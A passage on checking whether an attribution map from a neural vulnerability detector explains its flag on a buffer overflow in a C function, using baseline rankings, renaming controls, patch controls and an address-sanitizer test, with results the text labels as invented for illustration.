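Suppose a tool flags `read_name` with a probability of 0.91 and gives line 4, the call to `log_debug`, the highest attribution score. The checks below start with the attribution map and end with the program. Their results are invented to show what a team could conclude from each check.

| Check | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the method with random and simple rankings on many functions | It does no better | Don't use it to order lines |
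| Apply other methods and retrain the detector with new random seeds | Line 4 stays first | The highlight isn't peculiar to one method or training run |
| | The order changes | Don't present one ranking as the explanation |
| Rename `log_debug` throughout the program | The probability falls to 0.38 | The name is a cause of the prediction and a spurious feature |
| | The probability stays near 0.91 | The name alone doesn't explain the flag |
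| Add the missing length check and rerun the detector | The flag disappears | The detector responds to something in the patch |
| | The flag remains | Don't use this detector to confirm the repair |
| Run the original and patched code on a 200-byte packet | Only the original crashes | The overflow is real, and the patch stops it for this input |
| | Neither crashes | Check the test and keep investigating |

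The first check requires many functions with reliable labels, because any ranking can do well on a single function by chance. A simple ranking might put calls that copy memory first and order the remaining lines at random. For `read_name`, this would put `memcpy` at the top without using a neural network. If a computationally intensive attribution method can't rank lines better than this simple rule, a reviewer is better off using the rule.

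Agreement between methods or retrained detectors is weaker evidence than it may appear, because several gradient-based methods can share a flaw and detectors trained on the same data can learn the same spurious feature. Disagreement is more informative about the ranking, since it shows that the top-ranked line depends on the method or random seed.

A test that renames `log_debug` needs a control, such as renaming `store_name`. If both changes lower the probability equally, the detector may be reacting to unfamiliar names in general. Other kinds of edit, such as changing the layout or the text of the log message, are also worth trying. Ganz (2023), in *Software Defect Localization Using Explainable Deep Learning*, warns that even simple syntax changes can remove a correct flag.

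The patched version also needs a control, such as a version with the check `if (len > 4096) return -1;`, which still lets a 200-byte packet overflow the array. If the probability falls as much for this version, the detector is responding to the presence of a check and not to whether the check works.

For the last test, the team compiles both versions with an address sanitizer and calls `read_name` with a 200-byte packet. The original should stop at line 5, and the patched version should return $-1$. These results would confirm the overflow without using the detector or its map. A programmer who only wants to know whether the bug is real could run only this test.

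AI systems can now do some of this work. For example, Zhang and Chen's agent checked dataset labels by running the code. When it couldn't settle a case, it left the case undecided, which is the right way to treat a failed attempt to cause a crash.

However, calling `read_name` directly bypasses its callers, which may reject long packets. To find out whether the bug is exploitable, the team has to send the packet through the program's normal network interface. If the program rejects it, adding the length check is still sensible, because a future caller might let long packets through.
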